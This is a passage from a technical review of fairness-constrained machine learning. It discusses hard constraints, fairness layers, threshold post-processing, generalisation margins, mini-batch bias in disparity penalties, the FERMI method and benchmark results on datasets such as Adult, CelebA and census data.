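Hard limits can't prevent useless solutions either. Khatti and colleagues also trained models under two fairness criteria at once, each with a required ratio of 0.8. On Law School, accuracy stayed at 90.1%. On Adult, it fell to 75.7%, compared with 81.4% and 84.6% under each criterion alone. The model classified 69% of men and 89% of women correctly, almost exactly the share of each group with low incomes. It appears to have met both requirements by predicting a low income for nearly everyone.

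### Difference-of-convex constraints

In *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) also use hard limits but require fairness only over part of the score range. They reason that disputes mostly concern people near the cutoff. For example, a school will accept its strongest applicants and reject its weakest regardless.

In the simpler of the two criteria, a developer chooses a range of acceptance rates, such as 5% to 30%, and replaces any group's rate that falls outside the range with the nearest endpoint. The measure is the difference between the two resulting rates, divided by the width of the range. If the model accepts 40% of one group and 20% of the other, the first rate becomes 30%, and the measure is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. The stricter criterion requires the groups' scores to have the same distribution within the range, so it doesn't depend on one threshold.

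To train under these limits, He and colleagues replace the step with the clipped score described earlier. It is the difference of two convex functions, max(0, r + ½) and max(0, r − ½). For a linear model, each constraint then has the form

P(w) − Q(w) ≤ 0

where P and Q are convex functions of the weights w. Only the term −Q makes the constraint non-convex. As in the convex-concave procedure of Zafar's team, the algorithm repeatedly replaces Q with its tangent at the current weights and solves the resulting convex problem.

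He and colleagues solve each convex problem only approximately. Each step reduces the loss if the current weights nearly satisfy the constraints, and otherwise reduces the largest violation. They prove that the procedure gets close to a point where, up to an error of ε, no small change in the weights would reduce the loss without breaking a constraint. The number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many. The solution may still be far from the global optimum, and the limit on disparity applies to the clipped score rather than the decisions.

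On versions of Adult, Bank Marketing and Law School, the method was more accurate than every alternative at each level of fairness under the stricter criterion. Under the simpler criterion, it led on Adult and Bank Marketing only at high levels of fairness. Most of the alternatives enforced other criteria, based on how often a member of one group outscores a member of another, so their worse results here are unsurprising.

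### Fairness layers

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, build the limit into the network itself. Their fairness layer comes after the network's last layer and takes the raw scores z of a whole batch of people. It returns the closest scores p that meet the limit:

minimise Σ (p_i − z_i)² subject to |average of p over group a − average of p over group b| ≤ ε

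Suppose the groups are equal in size, ε is 0, and group a's average score is 1 higher than group b's. The layer then lowers every score in group a by 0.5 and raises every score in group b by 0.5. During training, as gradients pass through the layer, it removes the part of the gradient that would widen the gap beyond the limit. The network therefore learns to produce scores that predict well after the layer corrects them.

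The guarantee covers average scores, not decisions. Among the ten applicants, both groups have an average score of 0, so the layer would leave their scores unchanged and the DDP would stay at 0.6. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that a condition on decisions would make the layer's optimisation problem non-convex and non-differentiable. The guarantee is exact in tasks such as predicting wages, where the goal is equal average predictions or errors.

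The layer also requires each person's group when the model is in use, and a person's final score depends on who else is in the batch. Lowering all of group a's scores by 0.5 has the same effect on decisions as raising that group's threshold by 0.5. In classification, the layer is therefore equivalent to using a separate threshold for each group.

Troxell and colleagues report that their comparison method was extremely sensitive to the penalty weight, λ. They used it to predict defaults in a set of 2,102 small-business loan applications, penalising differences in average score between rural and other businesses and between new and established ones. Increasing λ slightly often produced a model that predicted default for everyone or for no one. Squared, absolute and other penalties all behaved this way. They gave up tuning λ for this experiment and reported only the results for λ = 1,000, where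 the model also gave every applicant the same prediction.

In a task with 1,200 employees and ten fairness conditions on predicted wages, the penalised model met one condition at λ = 1, nine at λ = 10 and all ten at λ = 100. Its squared error at λ = 100 was 0.0933, compared with 0.0834 for the fairness layer. The difference was much larger for photographs in CelebA, where one network detected smiles with 91.8% accuracy using the layer but 50.1%, about chance, using a penalty.

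Penalties do not have to fail this badly. Bendekgey and Sudderth also trained networks to detect smiles on CelebA, and their log-sigmoid penalties kept accuracy far above chance. Troxell and colleagues required average scores to agree within 0.001 and prioritised that limit when choosing the penalty weight λ, which led to very large values. Their results are good evidence that a penalty is a poor way to enforce a very tight limit, but weaker evidence about moderate limits.

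### Adjusting thresholds after training

A developer can also train the most accurate model possible, ignoring fairness, and then choose a threshold for each group to equalise the rates. This method, called post-processing, works directly with decisions, so it needs no surrogate for the disparity. In the example with ten applicants, a developer who wanted to accept one in five from each group would accept the person with score 4 in group b and choose one of the four people with score 1 in group a by lottery. Without a lottery, the groups can have equal acceptance rates only if everyone is accepted or no one is.

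We have good theoretical reason to expect this to work, because under Menon and Williamson's rule the best classifier for a demographic-parity penalty has exactly this form if the group label is an input and the probabilities are correct.

The main practical evidence comes from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* by Cruz and Hardt (2023), who trained more than 11,000 models for 11 prediction tasks on six data sets. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model after training could achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. Earlier comparisons often gave competing methods different underlying models, so a method could look fairer at a given accuracy just because its underlying model was better. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this by removing each model's fairness adjustment before comparing the models.

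This result seriously challenges the other methods, at least where the group label is available at decision time. However, the study concerns error rates, and its result may not hold for every kind of model. On image tasks, Troxell and colleagues compared their layer with a network that applies the same correction only after training. The smile detector above was 88.8% accurate with the later correction, three percentage points lower than with the layer. Both versions equalise average scores instead of rates, so the comparison does not directly test group thresholds.

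The main practical objection is that the method needs the group label, which many lenders and employers do not collect or are not allowed to use. The method can also treat two people with identical features differently because they belong to different groups, which Bendekgey and Sudderth note is illegal in some domains. In US employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment-related tests.

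Agarwal and colleagues add that post-processing does not always find the most accurate fair classifier. A simple model's few parameters may be fitted to suit prediction without a fairness constraint, and no choice of thresholds can then recover what a different model would have learned.

One alternative is to estimate each person's group from their other features and adjust the decision to match. Bendekgey and Sudderth see little moral difference between this and using the group label itself, and they note that it often fails to reduce disparity by much. Their moral objection seems to apply to penalties too, because the best classifier under a demographic-parity penalty also adjusts each person's probability by how common their features are in group a, though without explicitly estimating their group.

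### From training data to new people

A model that meets a fairness limit exactly on its training data will exceed it in the wider population about half the time. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove this for large samples in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*. Training under a limit usually ends with a model right at the limit, because allowing more disparity would lower the loss. The disparity in a random sample is about as likely to be below the true disparity as above it, so the true disparity exceeds the limit about half the time.

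The obvious remedy is a margin. To meet the limit with probability 1 − α, a developer can require

disparity on the training data + z_α · (its standard error) ≤ ε

where z_α is 1.64 for a probability of 95%. With 500 people per group, the standard error of the DDP is at most 0.032, so the margin is at most about 0.052. To be 95% sure of a true DDP below 0.1, the developer may have to aim for 0.048 in training. With 50,000 people per group, the margin shrinks to about 0.005.

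But the standard error depends on the model, and adding it generally makes a convex constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold for every reweighting of the training data within a certain distance of equal weights, which has almost the same effect as adding the standard error. That distance depends only on the chosen probability and the number of people, so the developer doesn't have to estimate a standard error.

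Fairness limits contain step functions, so Xue and colleagues borrow the proxy-Lagrangian idea of updating the model with a sigmoid or hinge surrogate and updating λ with the exact decisions. They tested this with logistic regression on Adult, with limits on the absolute DDP between 0.01 and 0.05, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Models trained with the ordinary constraint exceeded the limit on test data about half the time, as predicted. Those trained with the new constraint met it about as often as intended, at each of four target probabilities from 60% to 95%. Replacing the ordinary constraint with the new one at the 95% target raised the error rate by about two percentage points.

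The chance of meeting every constraint falls quickly as constraints are added. If ten constraints are independent and each holds with probability 0.95, all ten hold with probability 0.60. With the ordinary method, that probability would be about 0.001. Developers can compensate by setting a higher probability for each constraint, but that widens every margin.

The theory assumes smooth functions, a single best model and a large sample. A neural network that can memorise its training data does not fit these assumptions, and its disparity on new data may be far larger than a margin of this kind allows for. Troxell and colleagues found such failures when they trained networks with 15 hidden layers on 32 artificial data sets. They chose λ on separate validation data to keep the difference in average predictions between groups below 0.05. The penalised model still exceeded the limit in 11 cases,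 and in four of them the difference was more than 15 times the limit. A gap between the surrogate and the real disparity cannot explain these failures, because the task was to predict a number and the penalty measured the disparity itself.

Developers can also hold back part of the data and use it to adjust the trained model until it meets the limit. This is simple, but Xue and colleagues point out that it gives no precise control over the probability of a violation. Both approaches assume that new people come from the same population as the training data, so neither guarantee applies if a lender starts advertising in another region.

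The fairness layer avoids the problem for average scores because it computes its correction from the new people it scores. If they arrive one at a time, a batch has no gap between groups to correct. Troxell and colleagues therefore let small batches exceed the limit and increase a penalty weight whenever they do. In the long run, this keeps the average gap per batch, weighted by batch size, at or below the limit, though people who arrive early may face a larger gap.

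## What happens with mini-batches, small groups and neural networks?

Neural networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and update their parameters after each one. A signed disparity penalty suits this kind of training because it is a sum of terms, one per person. An absolute or squared penalty can't be split up this way, so small batches inflate it, and training responds to a disparity that may not exist. The error is largest when a group has only a few members in each batch. Penalties still make neural networks fairer in large experiments, but fairness varies more between runs than accuracy does.

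### Bias in batch estimates

The ordinary training loss is an average over people, so the average over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of it (right on average). Gradient descent works with noisy gradients as long as they are unbiased, because the errors cancel over many steps.

Sampling errors in an absolute disparity do not cancel across mini-batches. Suppose a model has a true disparity of 0, and the measured differences in two batches are 0.2 and −0.2. The signed differences average 0, but the absolute differences average 0.2. More training steps don't help, because absolute differences are never negative and so can't offset each other.

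The effect is large at common batch sizes. If a model accepts exactly half of each group and a batch contains 16 people from each, the difference in acceptance rates has a standard deviation of √(0.25/16 + 0.25/16), or 0.177. The average absolute difference is 0.14, although the true disparity is 0. The table gives the same calculation for other batches.

| People from a and b | Standard deviation | Average absolute difference | Average squared difference |
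|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 0.177 | 0.140 | 0.031 |
| 28 and 4 | 0.267 | 0.216 | 0.071 |
| 128 and 128 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| 2,048 and 2,048 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |

These figures come from counting decisions. A smooth surrogate usually varies less from person to person, so the bias is smaller, but a sharp surrogate behaves almost like a count.

The absolute penalty is biased mainly near parity. If the true acceptance rates are 0.8 and 0.2, the difference in a batch with 16 people per group almost never has the wrong sign, so the average absolute difference is 0.6, the true value. At parity, the difference is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so each step pushes the model towards one group or the other with the full strength of λ.

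A squared penalty is biased at every disparity. Write d for the true surrogate disparity, V_a and V_b for the variance of the surrogate g within each group, and m_a and m_b for the number of people from each group in the batch. Then

average squared batch difference = d² + V_a/m_a + V_b/m_b

Training on batches therefore adds an unintended penalty on the variance within each group. This penalty is smallest when the model makes the same decision for everyone in a group, so it favours constant classifiers, which are useless. With 16 people per group, a model that accepts half of each group has an expected squared penalty of 0.031, one that accepts a tenth of each has 0.011, and one that accepts nobody has 0, although all three have a true disparity of 0. At λ = 5, moving from the first model to the second lowers the training objective by 0.1, not counting any change in prediction loss.

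Developers who lack memory for large batches often add up gradients from several small batches before updating the model. *FairNVT* (2026) does this when training vision transformers (neural networks for images) with a fairness loss, and notes that the loss is still computed separately for each small batch. Adding up the gradients reduces the noise but leaves the same bias as in the small batches.

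### Signed penalties and fixed group counts

A signed penalty avoids the problem if the developer knows the groups' shares of the full data set, p_a and p_b. Bendekgey and Sudderth write it as an average over people, in which each person contributes

g(f(x))/p_a if they are in group a, and −g(f(x))/p_b if they are in group b

Averaging these terms over all the data gives exactly the difference between the two groups' averages of g. Averaging them over a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of that difference, even though some batches may contain nobody from one group. Suppose group b makes up 5% of the data and each batch has 32 people. About 19% of batches then contain nobody from group b, but each member of the group has a weight of 20, which makes up for these absences over many steps.

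The shares must come from the full data, because dividing by the number of group members in the batch leaves the difference undefined whenever a group is missing. Bendekgey and Sudderth also point out that some criteria do not split in this way. Predictive parity, for example, compares how often accepted people in each group have positive outcomes, so its denominators depend on the model's decisions.

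Khatti and colleagues instead draw a fixed number of people at random from each group and prove that the difference between the two sample averages, and hence its gradient, is unbiased. This holds as long as the sample includes at least one person from each group. The proof also covers their version of the four-fifths rule, because each of the rule's two inequalities is a weighted difference of the groups' averages.

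The theorem does not cover the squared penalty that they compare with hard constraints. If q is the signed surrogate disparity, the gradient of q² is 2q times the gradient of q. When both factors are estimated from the same people in a single batch, the errors in the two estimates are correlated. The average of the product then differs from the product of the averages, which is the same bias as before, now expressed in the gradient.

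Using one batch to estimate q and a second, independent batch to estimate its gradient solves this. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, test an algorithm called SSL-ALM that treats the squared terms in its objective this way. This requires a second sample at each step, and the estimates remain noisy. With an absolute penalty, the gradient estimate is still not exactly unbiased, because the sign of a noisy estimate is not an unbiased estimate of the true sign. But using two batches does stop the random pushes at parity from favouring constant classifiers, since the sign from one batch is independent of the gradient from the other.

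### FERMI

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, designed a method called FERMI to work with batches of any size. Its penalty is exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI), a measure of how strongly decisions depend on group membership:

ERMI = Σ p(j, r)² / (p(j) · p(r)) − 1

The sum runs over every combination of a decision j and a group r. Here p(j, r) is the share of people with that combination, p(j) is the share with that decision, and p(r) is the share in that group. ERMI is 0 exactly when decisions are independent of group, which is demographic parity. For other criteria, the method computes ERMI among people with the same true outcome.

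With two decisions and two groups, ERMI simplifies to a rescaled squared disparity:

ERMI = p_a · p_b · DDP² / (A(1 − A))

where A is the overall acceptance rate. For the ten applicants, A is 0.5 and ERMI is 0.36, the square of the DDP. Dividing by A(1 − A) makes the same difference count for more when acceptance is rare. For equal groups, acceptance rates of 2% and 1% give an ERMI about 17 times that of 52% and 51%.

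As a squared measure, ERMI would normally be biased in small batches. FERMI avoids this by rewriting the square as a maximum. In the simplest case,

q² = the largest value of 2vq − v² over all numbers v

The expression is largest when v = q. With q = 0.6, for example, v = 0.5 gives 0.35 and v = 0.6 gives 0.36. For a fixed v, the expression contains q but not q², so it splits into per-person terms, as a signed penalty does. Training then alternates between changing the model to lower the expression and changing v to raise it. The full method keeps one number like v for each combination of decision and group, and takes the group shares from the whole data set.

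The variable v acts as a running estimate of the disparity from many batches. If each step moves v a tenth of the way towards the latest batch difference, a standard deviation of 0.177 in the batch differences falls to about 0.04 in v. The model's step is proportional to v times a batch estimate of the gradient of q. This step is unbiased for the objective with v fixed at its current value, but it matches the original penalty only once v has reached the current model's disparity.

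Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI converges with any batch size, even one person, to a point where the expected size of the gradient is at most ε. Such a point need not be a global minimum. The number of gradient evaluations needed grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε takes 32 times as many. The proof of this rate assumes that every decision keeps at least some fixed share of the predictions. Without that assumption, the number grows as 1/ε⁸.

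The guarantee applies to a surrogate, because FERMI computes ERMI from predicted probabilities, as if the model accepted each person at random with that probability. For a two-way decision, this is equivalent to replacing the step with the sigmoid surrogate. The ten applicants then have an ERMI of 0.031 instead of 0.36. Unbiased gradients remove the error from sampling batches, but not the gap between the surrogate and the exact value.

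Lowy and colleagues trained logistic regression on Adult with batches of 1 to 64 people and compared FERMI with three other penalties that allow mini-batches. FERMI had the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity at every batch size. With a batch size of 4, it almost matched its own results on the full data. With a batch size of 1, none of the other methods beat a simple baseline that replaces a random share of the model's outputs with the most common outcome. This is unsurprising, since a difference between groups can't be measured from one person's data.

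They also trained a neural network to detect toxic comments and tried to equalise its false positive rates between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims or Jews. With batches of 128, FERMI and an existing penalty called MinDiff performed about equally well. With batches of 16, FERMI had the better trade-off.

Unbiased gradients probably explain only part of FERMI's lead. When every method used all the data at each step, FERMI still beat the others on Adult, including those with the same underlying objective. Lowy and colleagues leave the reason to future work. *f-FERM* (2023) later extended the min-max method to f-divergences, a wider family of dependence measures that includes ERMI.

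### Small and intersecting groups

Batch noise gets worse quickly as the number of groups grows. If a model accepts half of each of 14 groups, and each batch has 16 people from every group, the largest difference between any two groups' acceptance rates in a batch averages about 0.43, compared with 0.14 for two groups, even though the true rates are all equal. A penalty on the largest gap would mostly act on whichever groups had high or low rates by chance in that batch. If each batch has only 32 people in total and the 14 groups are equally common, any given group is missing from about 9% of batches.

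*MIFair* (2026), a method for groups defined by several attributes, estimates its penalty from mini-batches and warns that these must be large enough to represent every subgroup. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, so a batch of 4,096 would have only four people per subgroup on average.

Lowy and colleagues tested FERMI on a data set of US communities and their crime rates, using up to 18 yes-or-no attributes, which define up to 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible groups. FERMI had lower error than the comparison methods at the same level of fairness, and the difference grew with the number of attributes. But the data set describes only about 2,000 communities, so almost all the possible groups are empty. The experiment shows that FERMI can run with many groups but doesn't establish that it can guarantee fairness to each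 one.

ERMI can also be close to 0 when the model rejects everyone in a small group. With two possible decisions, ERMI equals the average squared deviation of the groups' acceptance rates from the overall rate A, weighted by group size and divided by A(1 − A). If A is 0.5 and the model rejects everyone in a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, that group adds only 0.001 to ERMI.

A developer can reduce the noise by drawing equal numbers from each group. With 32 people, changing the split from 28 and 4 to 16 and 16 reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 0.267 to 0.177. If the smaller group makes up 5% of the data, each of its members then appears 19 times as often as a member of the larger group. This encourages overfitting, as duplicating their records would. Equal sampling also gives both groups equal weight in the prediction loss, unless the developer reweights that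 loss or computes it on a separate batch. Kliachkin and colleagues balance only the samples they use to estimate their fairness constraints.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) studies the difference between a model's disparity on its training data and on new data. It presents a theory that unequal group sizes affect this difference, and reports tests of balanced batches on Adult and COMPAS as support.

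Fairness within each batch does not guarantee fairness overall if group shares vary between batches. Suppose one batch has 30 people from group a and 2 from group b, all with a score of 0.8, and another has 2 from group a and 30 from group b, all with a score of 0.2. The groups' averages are equal within each batch, but across both batches they are 0.76 for group a and 0.24 for group b. Troxell and colleagues account for this in a bound for their fairness layer. The bound adds correction terms for varying group shares to the limit within each batch. Their tests on FairFace, a set of face photographs with 14 protected groups, use batches of at least 14 people, one for each group.

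*FairNVT* compares batches of 256, 128 and 64, with mixed results. Performance hardly changed when the groups were men and women (57% and 43% of the training data). With two age groups (77% and 23%), smaller batches noticeably reduced performance on the prediction task. This fits the idea that small groups suffer most, although the drop was in prediction rather than fairness.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tests batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 on seven data sets. Larger batches tended to reduce violations of equalized odds on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, but increased them on two sets of skin images. The paper concludes that batch size has a minor and inconsistent effect and is a low priority for tuning. However, batch size also affects ordinary training, for example by changing the amount of noise in the loss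 gradient, so a comparison like this can't isolate the bias of a penalty.

### Experiments on images and text

Bendekgey and Sudderth used their per-person penalty to train deep networks on three data sets:

- CelebA, with 162,770 training photographs, where the task was to detect smiles and the groups were men and women.
- Faces of the World, with 6,171 training photographs from more varied angles and the same task.
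- Yelp, with 337,723 reviews by the site's 5,000 most prolific reviewers, where the task was to predict from the text whether a review gave at least four stars.

The image models were wide residual networks, trained on batches of only 32. The Yelp model was BERT, a language model that Google had trained on other text. The researchers inferred the reviewers' gender from their first names, which introduces some errors. The prediction loss included reviewers whose gender they could not infer and people of unknown gender in Faces of the World, but the penalty excluded them.

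When the linear penalty collapsed on CelebA, the average log-likelihood was 1,000 times worse than with the other surrogates. The collapse was milder on the other two data sets. Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect that pre-training helped there, because those networks started with features already useful for prediction. For Faces of the World, they first trained the network on CelebA, then froze its first two layers.

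The log-sigmoid and sigmoid surrogates reduced disparity on all three data sets without such a failure. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate than the others, perhaps because it creates more local minima. A baseline that reweights the data once before training often reduced disparity only slightly, which suggests that the correction's strength has to be tuned to the trained model.

That tuning takes a lot of computing time. On CelebA, one training run took 75 minutes on a graphics processor, and the researchers tried 21 values of λ for each surrogate, which comes to about 26 hours per surrogate. A BERT run took ten hours, so they tried only seven values. Because of the computing time, they also split each data set into training and test data only once, so the results do not show how much the disparities would vary with a different split. This uncertainty matters most for Yelp, where the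 disparities in the published curves range only from about −0.01 to 0.04.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, compared fairness methods on a much larger scale, with 45,079 training runs and 14,428 hours of computing on graphics processors. *FFB* stands for Fair Fairness Benchmark. It covers tables, photographs and text, and includes three kinds of method:

- Gap penalties use the difference between groups in average predicted probability, among everyone or among people with the same true outcome.
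- Independence penalties use broader measures of dependence between predictions and group. One of these is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect differences in the whole distribution of predictions.
- Adversarial methods train a second network to guess people's groups from the first network's predictions or internal features, and train the first network to prevent this.

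Before comparing them, Han and colleagues checked whether ordinary models were unfair on each data set, and often they were not. When predicting employment from census data, the DDP between men and women was only 0.006, so a method tested on that data could look successful without doing anything. By comparison, the DDP was 0.167 on Adult and 0.134 on COMPAS.

HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, especially on tabular data, but did worse on photographs. Its advantage over gap penalties on tabular data may come from comparing more than averages. Adversarial methods gave scattered results and were hard to control.

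For most of the other methods, a larger λ gave a smaller disparity, which is more encouraging than the irregular results of Khatti and colleagues. But when networks in the benchmark classified the toxicity of online comments, changing λ had no visible effect on the DDP.

Fairness also fluctuated much more than accuracy during training, and its standard deviation between runs was larger. Han and colleagues stabilised it by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, in stages and stopping once the rate was very small. Without this, a developer who stops at an arbitrary step could get a fair or unfair model by luck.

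Batch noise is one plausible cause of these fluctuations. The benchmark used batches of 32 for COMPAS, 128 for photographs, 1,024 for Adult and 4,096 for the largest census data sets. In a batch of 32 people, the absolute difference between groups can average 0.14 or more even when the true disparity is zero, which is about as large as the real disparity on COMPAS. But each batch size was chosen to suit the size of the data set, so the results do not separate the effect of batches from that of having less data.

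### Neural networks with fairness constraints

Kliachkin and colleagues compared algorithms that train neural networks under hard constraints and estimate both the loss and the constraints from samples. They found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for this setting, where the loss and constraints are non-convex and may have kinks. SSL-ALM, for example, had been proven to converge only for linear constraints.

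Another of their algorithms, Stochastic Ghost, chooses each step by solving a small optimisation problem. When the inputs are noisy, the solution is usually biased, even if every input estimate is unbiased. The algorithm therefore solves the problem for four batches (a large one, its two halves and a separate single sample) and combines the solutions so that the biases cancel on average. The large batch has a random size, and Stochastic Ghost's results were more variable than those of SSL-ALM.

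Kliachkin and colleagues' first experiment used 17,917 census records from Oklahoma to predict whether someone's income exceeds $50,000, with white and non-white people as the groups. The network had two hidden layers, and the constraint limited the difference between the groups' average losses. The table gives averages on test data over ten runs. They report half the DDP, so the DDP values here are twice theirs.

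| Training method | Absolute DDP | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| Penalty on accuracy differences | 0.182 | 0.211 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.206 | 0.212 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.166 | 0.223 |
| SSL-ALM without smoothing | 0.116 | 0.244 |

The version that reduced disparity the most still left a gap of more than ten percentage points. It also had the highest error rate, and it made the difference between groups in how often a given prediction was correct much larger. The switching method, which takes a step to reduce the loss when the constraint is nearly satisfied and a step to reduce the violation otherwise, did not lower the DDP.

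The choice of constraint explains much of this. Equal average losses do not require equal acceptance rates. In these data, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people had incomes above $50,000, so a model that predicted every income correctly would have almost no loss in either group but a DDP of 0.101. Kliachkin and colleagues chose the loss because it is continuous. Their results are useful for comparing optimisation algorithms, but they provide little evidence of how well those algorithms would control a disparity in decisions.

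A second experiment, on census records from Virginia with five groups defined by marital status, compared three constrained algorithms with a penalty on the absolute deviation of each group's loss from the average. The penalised network met all the limits on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. Otherwise, it performed comparably to the constrained networks. Its main disadvantage was the search for λ, and it was more sensitive to λ than the constrained algorithms, especially SSL-ALM, were to their own settings.
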